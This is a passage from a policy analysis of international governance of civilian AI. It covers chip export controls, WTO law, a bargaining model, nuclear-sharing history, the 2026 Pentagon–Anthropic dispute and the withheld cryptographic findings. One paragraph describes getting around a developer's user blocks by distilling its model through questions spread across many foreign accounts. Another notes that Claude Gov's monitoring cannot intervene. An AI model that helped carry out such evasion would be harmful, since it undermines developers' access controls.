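The export ban has a firmer basis because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. By late 2026 the United States still restricted sales of these chips to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these controls as a de facto limit on access to compute. They show that a government can withhold chips, but they depend on rivalry between the two countries, so China could not get them lifted by regulating its AI companies well.

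The United States came closer to conditional access in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule on chip exports to most of the world. It would have given easier access to buyers that met security requirements. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats the rule as a sign that governments are willing to tie market access to verifiable compliance. The withdrawal is at least as strong a sign that a new government can drop such a policy.

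US controls have also been open to bargaining. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. If the largest supplier sells exceptions, other members will have little reason to turn away their own customers.

Smugglers can more easily supply enough chips to exceed a modest training threshold than enough to train a frontier model. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. By the earlier calculation for licensed data centres, they could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a month. That is five times the training threshold suggested for the IAIO, but about 1 per cent of the compute used to train Grok 4. A chip ban could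 therefore slow an uncertified state's largest projects while failing to stop many smaller ones that the regime is also meant to license.

A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. It can train a model in a foreign data centre over the internet without moving any hardware. The licensing rules for data centres would close part of this gap by making operators turn away unlicensed customers. Operators would have to identify their customers, including any that used a front company, and regulators would need reliable records of where chips are.

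A developer can get around the ban on exporting models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. This doesn't require the stronger model's file. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A company can block users in an uncertified state, but a determined developer can spread its questions over many accounts in other countries. Companies can look for suspicious patterns and check the identity of heavy users, though this places some burden on ordinary customers.

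A developer using distillation still needs chips and a reasonably capable model of its own to train, and the copy may lack some of the original's abilities. Distillation also complicates the import ban, because a company in a certified state could distil a model from an uncertified one. The new model would meet the rule on where companies train their models, although many of its abilities would come from outside the regime. The IAIO would have to decide whether training data from an uncertified model counts as part of the supply chain.

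### World Trade Organization rules

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate unfairly between one another's goods and services. Trager and colleagues argue that the import and export restrictions would still be lawful. The WTO's agreements on goods and services allow measures necessary to protect life or health, if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. The agreement on technical barriers to trade also lets governments set safety requirements and encourages them to follow international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

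A government that relied on the safety exception might have to pass a "necessity test". WTO judges would consider how important the aim was, how much the measure contributed to it, how far it restricted trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that the importance of preventing AI disasters would weigh heavily in the regime's favour. They expect restrictions that follow agreed standards and effectively reduce the risks to pass the test.

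The contribution and the alternative are the weak points. A complaining state could say that some of its companies make safe models, and that importers could test those models one by one. Certifying whole states would shut out a careful company if its government was careless. Trager and colleagues would have to argue that testing a finished model cannot replace supervision during training. They also note that it is debatable whether the exceptions cover how a company makes a product as well as the product itself.

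The WTO has judged a similar scheme, a US ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States applied it, partly because the United States pressed other countries to adopt essentially the American programme and negotiated seriously with only some of them. The Appellate Body accepted a more flexible version in 2001. An AI regime would be more likely to survive a WTO challenge if it certified different laws that achieved the same result and gave every state a fair hearing.

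Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a body's standards count as international only if all WTO members can join the body. If a small group of like-minded states founded the IAIO and kept its membership closed, its standards would carry less legal weight against countries outside it.

Governments could instead invoke the security exception, which covers action that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. It applies only in listed circumstances, such as trade in military supplies or an emergency in international relations. WTO panels have held since 2019 that they may review whether those circumstances exist, though the United States rejects that view. The exception suits the chip ban better than the import ban, since routine certification of civilian products does not look much like an emergency. The exemption for military AI further weakens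 the argument, because a government would be citing national security to restrict civilian products while leaving out the systems most closely connected with security.

It is also uncertain how existing trade law applies to AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge the debate and assume that trade law does apply. A model inside a machine may count as part of a good, while access to the same model over the internet looks more like a service, and countries have made different commitments on services.

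A defeat at the WTO might have little immediate effect. The Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore often prevent a final ruling by appealing. That gives founders some freedom to act, but an excluded state could retaliate without waiting for a judgment. China, for example, restricted exports of rare earths, which many electronics manufacturers need, during its tariff dispute with the United States in 2025.

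## Why states might accept limits on civilian AI

Trade penalties put the least pressure on the United States and China, so both would need other reasons to limit their own AI companies. Trager and colleagues think they have such reasons, because either country could suffer from an accident that began in the other, and a civilian regime would not restrict their armed forces or intelligence services.

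### What four kinds of state would gain

The leading state, currently the United States, would gain protection from other countries' mistakes. American companies would follow one set of minimum standards instead of many, and they would prefer their competitors to bear the same costs. Trager and colleagues point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which US industry is thought to have supported partly for this reason. In return, the United States would have to accept slower product releases and some risk that rivals would learn its companies' secrets.

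China would get the same protection from accidents as the United States, its main rival, and a say in standards that American companies might otherwise set by default. But it has more to fear from rules that preserve the current order. A cap on the size of new training runs, for example, would do more harm to a country that is catching up than to one that has already trained its largest models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, as an unfair attempt to preserve an American advantage.

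Middle powers such as Britain, Japan, India and the members of the European Union have competent regulators but few frontier developers. They depend on foreign models whose training they cannot inspect. According to Trager and colleagues, global supply chains can make AI products almost impossible for a regulator to understand unless it can rely on the standards of regulators elsewhere. Middle powers would therefore gain a lot from pooled expertise. Few of their companies train models large enough to need a licence, so they would give up little beyond the ability to attract developers with lighter regulation.

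Developing states mostly want access to AI. Joining would require little of them if the IAIO monitored firms on their behalf. They mainly worry that richer countries would write the rules and keep the best technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* warns that a regime run by a "club" of advanced states could deepen global inequality. Critics make the same complaint about the nuclear regime.

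All four kinds of state would remain free to develop military AI, but this freedom is worth much more to the United States and China than to the others. A small state with no military AI programme gains almost nothing from the exemption and might well prefer rules that also covered its neighbours' armies.

### A worked example of the bargain

A government in Washington or Beijing might have to decide whether to sign an agreement limiting civilian AI. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

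A full agreement, covering both civilian and military AI, would bring the country safety worth 10. Compliance would cost 2, and foreign inspections of military sites would expose secrets worth another 2. The government also sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival will cheat and gain a military advantage, which would cost the country 30. The expected military loss is therefore:

0.3 × 30 = 9

The agreement as a whole is worth:

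10 − 2 − 2 − 9 = −3

The government refuses, even though it values safety highly.

A civilian agreement brings less safety, worth 6, because military accidents can still happen. Compliance still costs 2. The country's own regulators inspect its companies, so assume that no secrets leak. Assume also that its armed forces carry on exactly as before, so there is no military loss:

6 − 2 = 4

The government signs. By exempting military AI, it has given up safety worth 4 and avoided costs worth 11.

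The assumption of no military loss is doubtful, because armed forces use technology that companies develop. Let *f* be the fraction of the expected military loss that would follow from limits on civilian AI alone. The civilian agreement is then worth:

6 − 2 − 9*f* = 4 − 9*f*

This falls below zero once *f* exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44.

| *f* | Expected military loss | Value of the civilian agreement | Does the government sign? |
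|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | Yes |
| 0.44 | 4 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.7 | 6.3 | −2.3 | No |
| 1 | 9 | −5 | No |

If *f* is 1, the civilian agreement is even worse for the government than the full one, because it brings the same military loss but less safety.

### Why dual use matters so much

Safety rules for airliners have little effect on military power. A stricter rule on emergency exits in passenger aircraft, for example, doesn't affect an air force's fighters. General-purpose AI is different because one training run can produce both the model that a bank uses and the model that an intelligence agency adapts. If a regulator delays the run by six months, both the bank and the agency get the model six months later.

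*f* also depends on the rule. A company can make its public chatbot refuse to explain how to produce a nerve agent and still supply the army with a version that answers, so *f* for that rule is close to zero. For a rule that makes companies protect their models from theft, *f* may be negative, because better security also helps national defence. A strict cap on training compute, which Trager and colleagues mention as one way to manage the risks of models of unprecedented size, would have a high *f* unless the state trained larger models itself.

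Negotiators could therefore start with the rules that burden armed forces least. But some of the rules that would do most for safety, such as the power to stop a dangerous training run, are among those with the highest *f*. If negotiators drop them, the agreement's safety benefit may fall below 6.

The value of *f* can also differ between two governments under the same rule. A country whose armed forces rely on private developers has more to lose from limits on companies than a country with large state laboratories. American officials could reasonably fear that a civilian regime would slow the Pentagon's suppliers while Chinese state projects continued. Chinese officials might worry that the Pentagon would use its much larger budget to move American work into exempt sites.

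The example also assumes a 30 per cent chance of cheating under either agreement, but under a civilian agreement the rival may have no need to cheat, because it can move the work into a military laboratory and still obey the treaty. If the government were certain the rival would do this, the expected military loss would be 30*f*, and the agreement would fail once *f* exceeded about 0.13.

Better verification would help the full agreement more than the civilian one. If the chance of cheating under each agreement fell to 10 per cent, the full agreement would be worth 3 and the civilian one 4 − 3*f*, so the government would prefer the full agreement whenever *f* was above one-third. Exempting military AI makes most sense when governments distrust each other and civilian limits barely affect their armed forces.

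Even a worthwhile agreement may not attract every state. The example compares signing with having no agreement, but a government might hope that others will sign without it. If it could enjoy safety worth 5 while staying outside, it would gain only 1 more by signing and still give up 2. Middle powers would be more tempted to stay out than the United States or China, because an agreement without either of those two would provide much less safety.

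### Sharing the benefits

Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO, or a separate organisation, should share safe AI technologies and help countries gain access to their benefits. This would make joining more attractive to states that have few AI companies to regulate.

Existing organisations make similar offers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five international security agreements, reports that the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry. Both have nearly universal membership, with 178 and 193 members respectively. The case studies do not separate the effect of this help from other reasons for joining, such as fear of chemical weapons.

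The benefits of AI could include training for officials and engineers, computing time, finished applications such as weather forecasts, and access to advanced models. If a country uses a model through an online service, the owner can cut off its access for breaking the rules, but also over an unrelated dispute. If the country instead receives the model's file, nobody can take it back, so the country can rely on it but the regime loses its leverage.

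*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours soft commitments to share benefits on the grounds that hard ones are "likely technically infeasible". A precise contract is difficult to write for technology that does not exist yet. A promise of access to "the best models" might be worth very little if the best models stayed inside a laboratory, and a government far ahead of the others could stop sharing.

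### Sharing knowledge to prevent a race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) offers a way to make such promises credible. In its mathematical model, two states compete to develop AI, with one ahead of the other. In each round, each state decides whether to do research, which costs money and may lead to a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery produces "transformative AI". The state that reaches it first gains a permanent advantage and the other suffers a permanent loss.

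The leader can also share knowledge at the end of each round. The leader has already tested what it shares, so the recipient can use the knowledge without repeating the leader's accidents.

Two states competing to develop transformative AI could make a pact. The state behind stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the other state an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both start racing and never cooperate again. Under the pact, the leader is sure of reaching transformative AI first. The other state gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

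Sharing knowledge with a rival would work better than paying it to stop its research. If the leading state made regular payments, it would stop once the rival was too far behind to resume the race, and the rival would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leading state paid everything at once, the rival could take the money and carry on with its research. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough to threaten to resume the race, which gives the leading state a continuing reason to keep its promise.

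Whether the pact works depends partly on how far the second state is behind. In one numerical example, it works only if the second state is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader is confident enough of winning that it would stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". It appears when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that the second state would keep researching however far behind it fell. If ordinary advances are worth less, a state that is far behind gives up or accepts a deal, and if they are worth too much, the states race whatever the gap.

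Heavy investment in commercial AI suggests that ordinary advances are now very valuable, which makes a pact harder to reach. But in the model, the prospects for a pact depend on how that value compares with the harm from accidents, so a serious accident could make governments more willing to cooperate.

*The IAEA Solution* also concludes that a pact does not require perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader who hides a discovery usually cannot sell products based on it, and that large-scale cheating would involve visible hiring and purchases. Both arguments are weaker if military work is exempt, because an intelligence agency can use a secret discovery without selling anything, and a military laboratory has a lawful reason to hire researchers and buy chips.

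A bigger difference is that the second state in the model gives up its pursuit of the dangerous technology altogether. Under a civilian regime, it would receive shared technology while its armed forces remained free to continue the race. The model therefore supports sharing technology in return for military restraint, which a civilian regime would not require. The pact would also need some way to measure knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could hand over all research up to a certain date, or reveal agreed milestones on a schedule.

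### Atoms for Peace

Governments have tried a similar exchange with nuclear technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries with nuclear knowledge would help others use it for energy, medicine and research. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this part of a formal bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

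Stafford and Trager regard the treaty as remarkably successful. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so, far fewer than observers once predicted. They think that civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do without the weapons, as did the protection that nuclear powers give their allies. H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), an online forum for historians and political scientists, published a more sceptical account, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop other countries getting the bomb. If pressure from the two superpowers was the main reason so few countries built nuclear weapons, the offer of civilian technology mattered less.

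Civilian assistance may even have helped nuclear weapons spread. In the 1960s the United States gave Iran a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to run it. Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, tested whether countries that received more peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He counted each country's civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between 1950 and 2000, and used a Cox regression to estimate how these agreements and other factors affected the time until a country started a weapons programme. The fuller models accounted for wealth, industrial capacity, military disputes, alliances and type of government, and used 5,597 observations, each covering one country in one year.

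Each additional agreement raised a country's chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year by about 11 per cent. This is a relative increase in a small risk, for example from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Each agreement also raised the chance of acquiring a weapon by 8 or 12 per cent, depending on which of two political science datasets Fuhrmann took his dates from.

In Fuhrmann's analysis, a state's risk of starting a nuclear weapons programme rises with each civilian nuclear cooperation agreement it receives. Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, the year its weapons programme began according to the dates he used. He calculated that its risk was 88 per cent higher in 1978 than in 1968 by adding together eight increases of 11 per cent. In a Cox model the increases compound, so the figure should be about 130 per cent.

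Having a military rival raised a country's risk of starting a nuclear weapons programme by 868 per cent, as much as more than 20 civilian nuclear agreements did. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), an article based on more than 2,000 such agreements, Fuhrmann found that assistance was especially likely to lead to weapons when the recipient also faced a security threat. Even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, increased the risk. Fuhrmann, who also uses the Indian and Pakistani programmes as case studies, concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

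These results do not show whether civilian nuclear assistance or the pursuit of weapons came first. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help. Fuhrmann tried to account for this by estimating the causes of assistance and weapons programmes together. But the dissertation also found that countries pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, so the pursuit of weapons probably led to some of the assistance.

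Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal. Kroenig's earlier research concerned a narrower kind of help he called sensitive assistance, meaning help with designing a weapon, or the supply of large amounts of weapons-grade material or plants for making it. If only this kind of help is dangerous, governments could share ordinary nuclear technology fairly safely. Fuhrmann accounted for sensitive assistance and still found that ordinary agreements increased the risk. He found that sensitive assistance made countries more likely to acquire a weapon, but found no consistent evidence that it made them more likely to start a weapons programme.

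Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the wider link between civilian and military nuclear technology. He found that countries generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons, and those that did were not significantly more likely to succeed.

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates political obstacles. Foreign suppliers and visible reactors give intelligence agencies more to watch, and reactors usually come with international safeguards. A country that depends on imported fuel and equipment also has more to lose from sanctions.

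Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because Fuhrmann studied civilian nuclear assistance and Miller studied nuclear energy programmes. Many countries signed cooperation agreements and trained scientists without building a power station. Assistance may give a country the skills to make a weapon, while close supervision of its energy programme may discourage it from using those skills.

The obstacles Miller describes are the more worrying part of the comparison for AI. They work because most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, so others can expose and punish a secret programme as a violation. A civilian AI regime would contain no such promise, so if a government used shared AI technology in a military programme, other governments might find out and still have no agreed reason to punish it.

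AI knowledge may also be easier to convert to military use than nuclear knowledge. A country with a nuclear power station still needs plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium before it can build a bomb, but a general-purpose model that writes software for a hospital can often write software for an army with little change. However, a country that can only use AI through an online service learns much less about making models than it would learn about reactors by running one.

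### Could a rival gain more than it gives up?

An obvious objection to the bargain, supported by the nuclear record, is that a rival might use the shared technology to strengthen its armed forces and give up little in return. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) explains how this could happen even if countries shared only safety research. A method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful. A rival may learn more than its partner from the results or from the people and resources involved. Joint projects can also expose secrets about other technologies that matter to national security.

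In the worked example, any such gain for the rival reduces the leading state's small surplus from the agreement, as does the military harm from civilian limits. If *f* is 0.2, the agreement is worth 2.2 to the leading state. The leader should refuse if sharing technology helps the rival's armed forces so much that the leader loses more than 2.2. Generous sharing is worthwhile for the leader only if civilian limits hardly affect its own forces.

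In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), when rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Sharing technology might then help it catch up and lead it to take the risk, unless the leader also shared what it knew about safety.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) replies that governments exaggerate how much they lose by regulating. It attributes this partly to companies that benefit from weak oversight and play up fears of foreign competition, and partly to "zero-sum bias", a tendency to see a situation as more competitive than it is. Both probably affect the debate. But a company's interest in an argument does not make the argument false, and some military advantages really are zero-sum, as when one side's better missile defence makes the other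 side's missiles less effective.

Safety methods are the best thing to share first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which one superpower had reason to share with the other. The United States benefits when nobody can fire a Russian missile without permission, and China would similarly benefit if American operators could control their AI models. Sharing safety methods would also signal a wish to cooperate, and if one country found a reliable way to control advanced AI, others would probably adopt it.

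Even sharing safety information can be difficult. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a 2024 study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Ding found that sharing information about more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because both sides risked revealing sensitive details. An AI safety method that requires knowledge of a model's internal design would raise the same problem, but a published test for dangerous behaviour would not.

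Governments sometimes put secrecy first even when the danger is plain. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information. They expect states to accept more openness about AI if those states believe the risks are greater.

### What governments said in 2025 and 2026

The United States has been the least willing to accept international limits, even on civilian AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as a race to win and promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. At the UN that September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI governance. Exempting military AI does not answer this objection. In terms of the worked example, American officials seem to think that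 the country would lose far more than 2 by complying, or that limits on companies would seriously harm national power.

China supports international cooperation on AI and founded WAICO to promote it. According to Xinhua, President Xi Jinping presented the organisation in July 2026 as an answer to the call of the Global South, and its founding agreement says AI should be beneficial, safe and fair. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that, at the same time, China offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

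Divided among some 130 developing countries, the training places come to about eight per country a year. The help is modest but specific, and countries do not have to accept limits on their AI industries to get it. China has therefore offered the benefits without asking for the restraint that Trager and colleagues want in exchange. Its statements about keeping AI safe and controllable do not commit it to letting an outside organisation judge how it regulates its companies.

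Developing states have responded much as the theory predicts. Ethiopia, Cameroon, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the first countries to join WAICO. Their membership shows that they want access and a voice, but it is poor evidence that they would accept strict rules, because none had to give up much to join. The IAIO would have to offer them more than WAICO does, or at least something different, such as access to leading American models.

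India has also put access and development first, including at the AI summit it hosted in February 2026. In guidelines published in November 2025, its technology ministry recommended relying mainly on existing laws for now instead of passing a separate AI law. India might therefore welcome shared technology and expertise more readily than a duty to license developers. It also has a growing AI industry and a military rivalry with China and Pakistan, so a defence exemption would matter more to it than to most middle powers.

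The European Union comes closest to fully accepting an international agreement that limits civilian AI and leaves out military and intelligence uses. It already regulates general-purpose models, leaves national security to its member states, and supports the proposal by Finland and Norway for an international safety monitor. Companies that sell in Europe already pay much of the cost of compliance, so an agreement with similar standards would add little to their costs and would make more of their competitors follow the same rules. But the EU has few frontier developers to limit. Britain, in a similar position, joined the United States in declining to endorse the Paris declaration in 2025, so middle powers do not all agree on such limits.

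## How civilian models and rules reach armed forces and intelligence services

Under a civilian regime, armed forces and intelligence services would still get much of their AI from the companies the regime regulates. They buy the companies' models and cloud services and rely on the same chips, staff and research. Governments in turn influence the companies through contract terms, secrecy, early access to discoveries and the power to compel production. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made many of the details public in court.

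### What the Pentagon gets from companies

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers and supplied through partner companies' platforms. Other contractors built Claude into their own products. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

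Some people also work in both the technology industry and the armed forces. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including one from Meta and one from OpenAI, as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on new technology.

Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker safeguards. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon also allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

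That policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

### The dispute over military use

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

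On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The California court later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

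Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military work. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Pentagon's technology, wrote the main justification. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, reports that Michael cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to change the model. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael said it raised concerns that Anthropic might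 disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

Different courts reached opposite results on the two designations. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation made under the narrower law. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, and that Anthropic had no secret access to models already running on national security systems. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to interpret. The court also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

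On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. It applied a 2018 procurement law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law targeted sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

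Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, concluded from three earlier cases that it would probably agree. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

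Even so, Claude may contribute to military systems indirectly. Government lawyers told the California court that the narrower designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports. Contractors could also use Claude in work for other customers. While the litigation continued, the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

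### Contracts with other developers

The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems. Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). That included all the work on Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps find targets. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

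Hegseth's January order applies to every AI contract, so the new suppliers have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause. He told Anthropic that other companies had never raised its concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. But when OpenAI announced its agreement in February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it included human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI's limits follow existing law and Pentagon policy, but such limits add little because the government can change its own policy. The companies have not published their full contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the terms differ from those Anthropic wanted.

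One company cannot hold out against the Pentagon for long if its competitors will take the work. Michael said that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model. With several suppliers, it can drop any one of them more easily. A licensing rule, such as a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities before release, would bind every developer in the country, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI.

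But the government that issued the licences would also be one of the developers' largest customers, and it has shown it will punish a company over contract terms. Companies might therefore hesitate to report a safety problem that could lose them military contracts.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Governments can also benefit from civilian AI by being the first to hear about discoveries made with it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

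The companies say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also say that the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and are unaffected. The National Security Agency (NSA) had called on 2 December for a faster move to those standards, and both companies now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

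Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms or said whether the weaknesses break any of them completely or only make them less secure than experts thought (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). This silence encouraged rumours that banks and much of the internet would soon be vulnerable. Cryptocurrency prices plunged that week, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

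Anthropic had published other cryptographic research. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company announced a theoretical attack on two post-quantum algorithms, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. It withheld the findings that concern cryptography people rely on today. This distinction is sensible because publishing a working method before users have changed their systems could help attackers.

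Since 1951, US law has allowed the government to order inventors to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. The companies have not mentioned any such order in this case and describe their secrecy as the result of consultation. As long as companies cooperate, a government can get much the same result without using its legal powers.

Intelligence officials now have a recognised role in this cooperation. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). After the December announcement, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, issued a statement reminding the companies of those commitments. Caputo and colleagues report that Clayton also chairs the administration's AI group, the "SI Force".

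The NSA protects American networks and also breaks foreign codes. If it knows how to exploit the weaknesses, it could use them against any country that is slow to change its cryptography, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. A civilian regime would regulate only the laboratories that discovered the weaknesses and would leave the agency free to exploit them.

An international organisation could require developers to warn all member states about discoveries like this one. Sharing the method would be dangerous, because every additional government that had it could use it or leak it. A warning that named the affected systems and said how urgently to replace them would carry less risk, though attackers could use the names to work out where to look. The December announcement gave the public less information than that. The companies argue that testing for such weaknesses gives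 defenders time to act and that other laboratories could make the same discoveries, which are also reasons to warn other countries early.

### What is known about China

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. A 2021 regulation also requires companies that make network products to report security flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. That regulation might not cover a mathematical weakness in a widely used cipher, but the intelligence law is so broad that a Chinese laboratory that found one could hardly refuse to share it with the state.

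Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, have also adapted a civilian model from abroad. In 2024 they described ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce them once people had the file, a weakness that Anthropic's two bans shared.

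There is much less evidence about current Chinese contracts. No Chinese developer is known to have challenged the army in open court, so there are no sworn statements about which safeguards remain in military versions of Chinese models or which terms companies have resisted. The laws set out what the state can demand, but they are poor evidence of how often it uses these powers or how much companies negotiate in private.

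### Whether civilian rules make military AI safer

Trager and colleagues hoped that safer civilian products would lead to safer military ones. Whether they do depends on how an agency obtains its model and how much the agency changes it. In the table, "civilian rules" means the training and testing rules that a licensed developer would have to follow.

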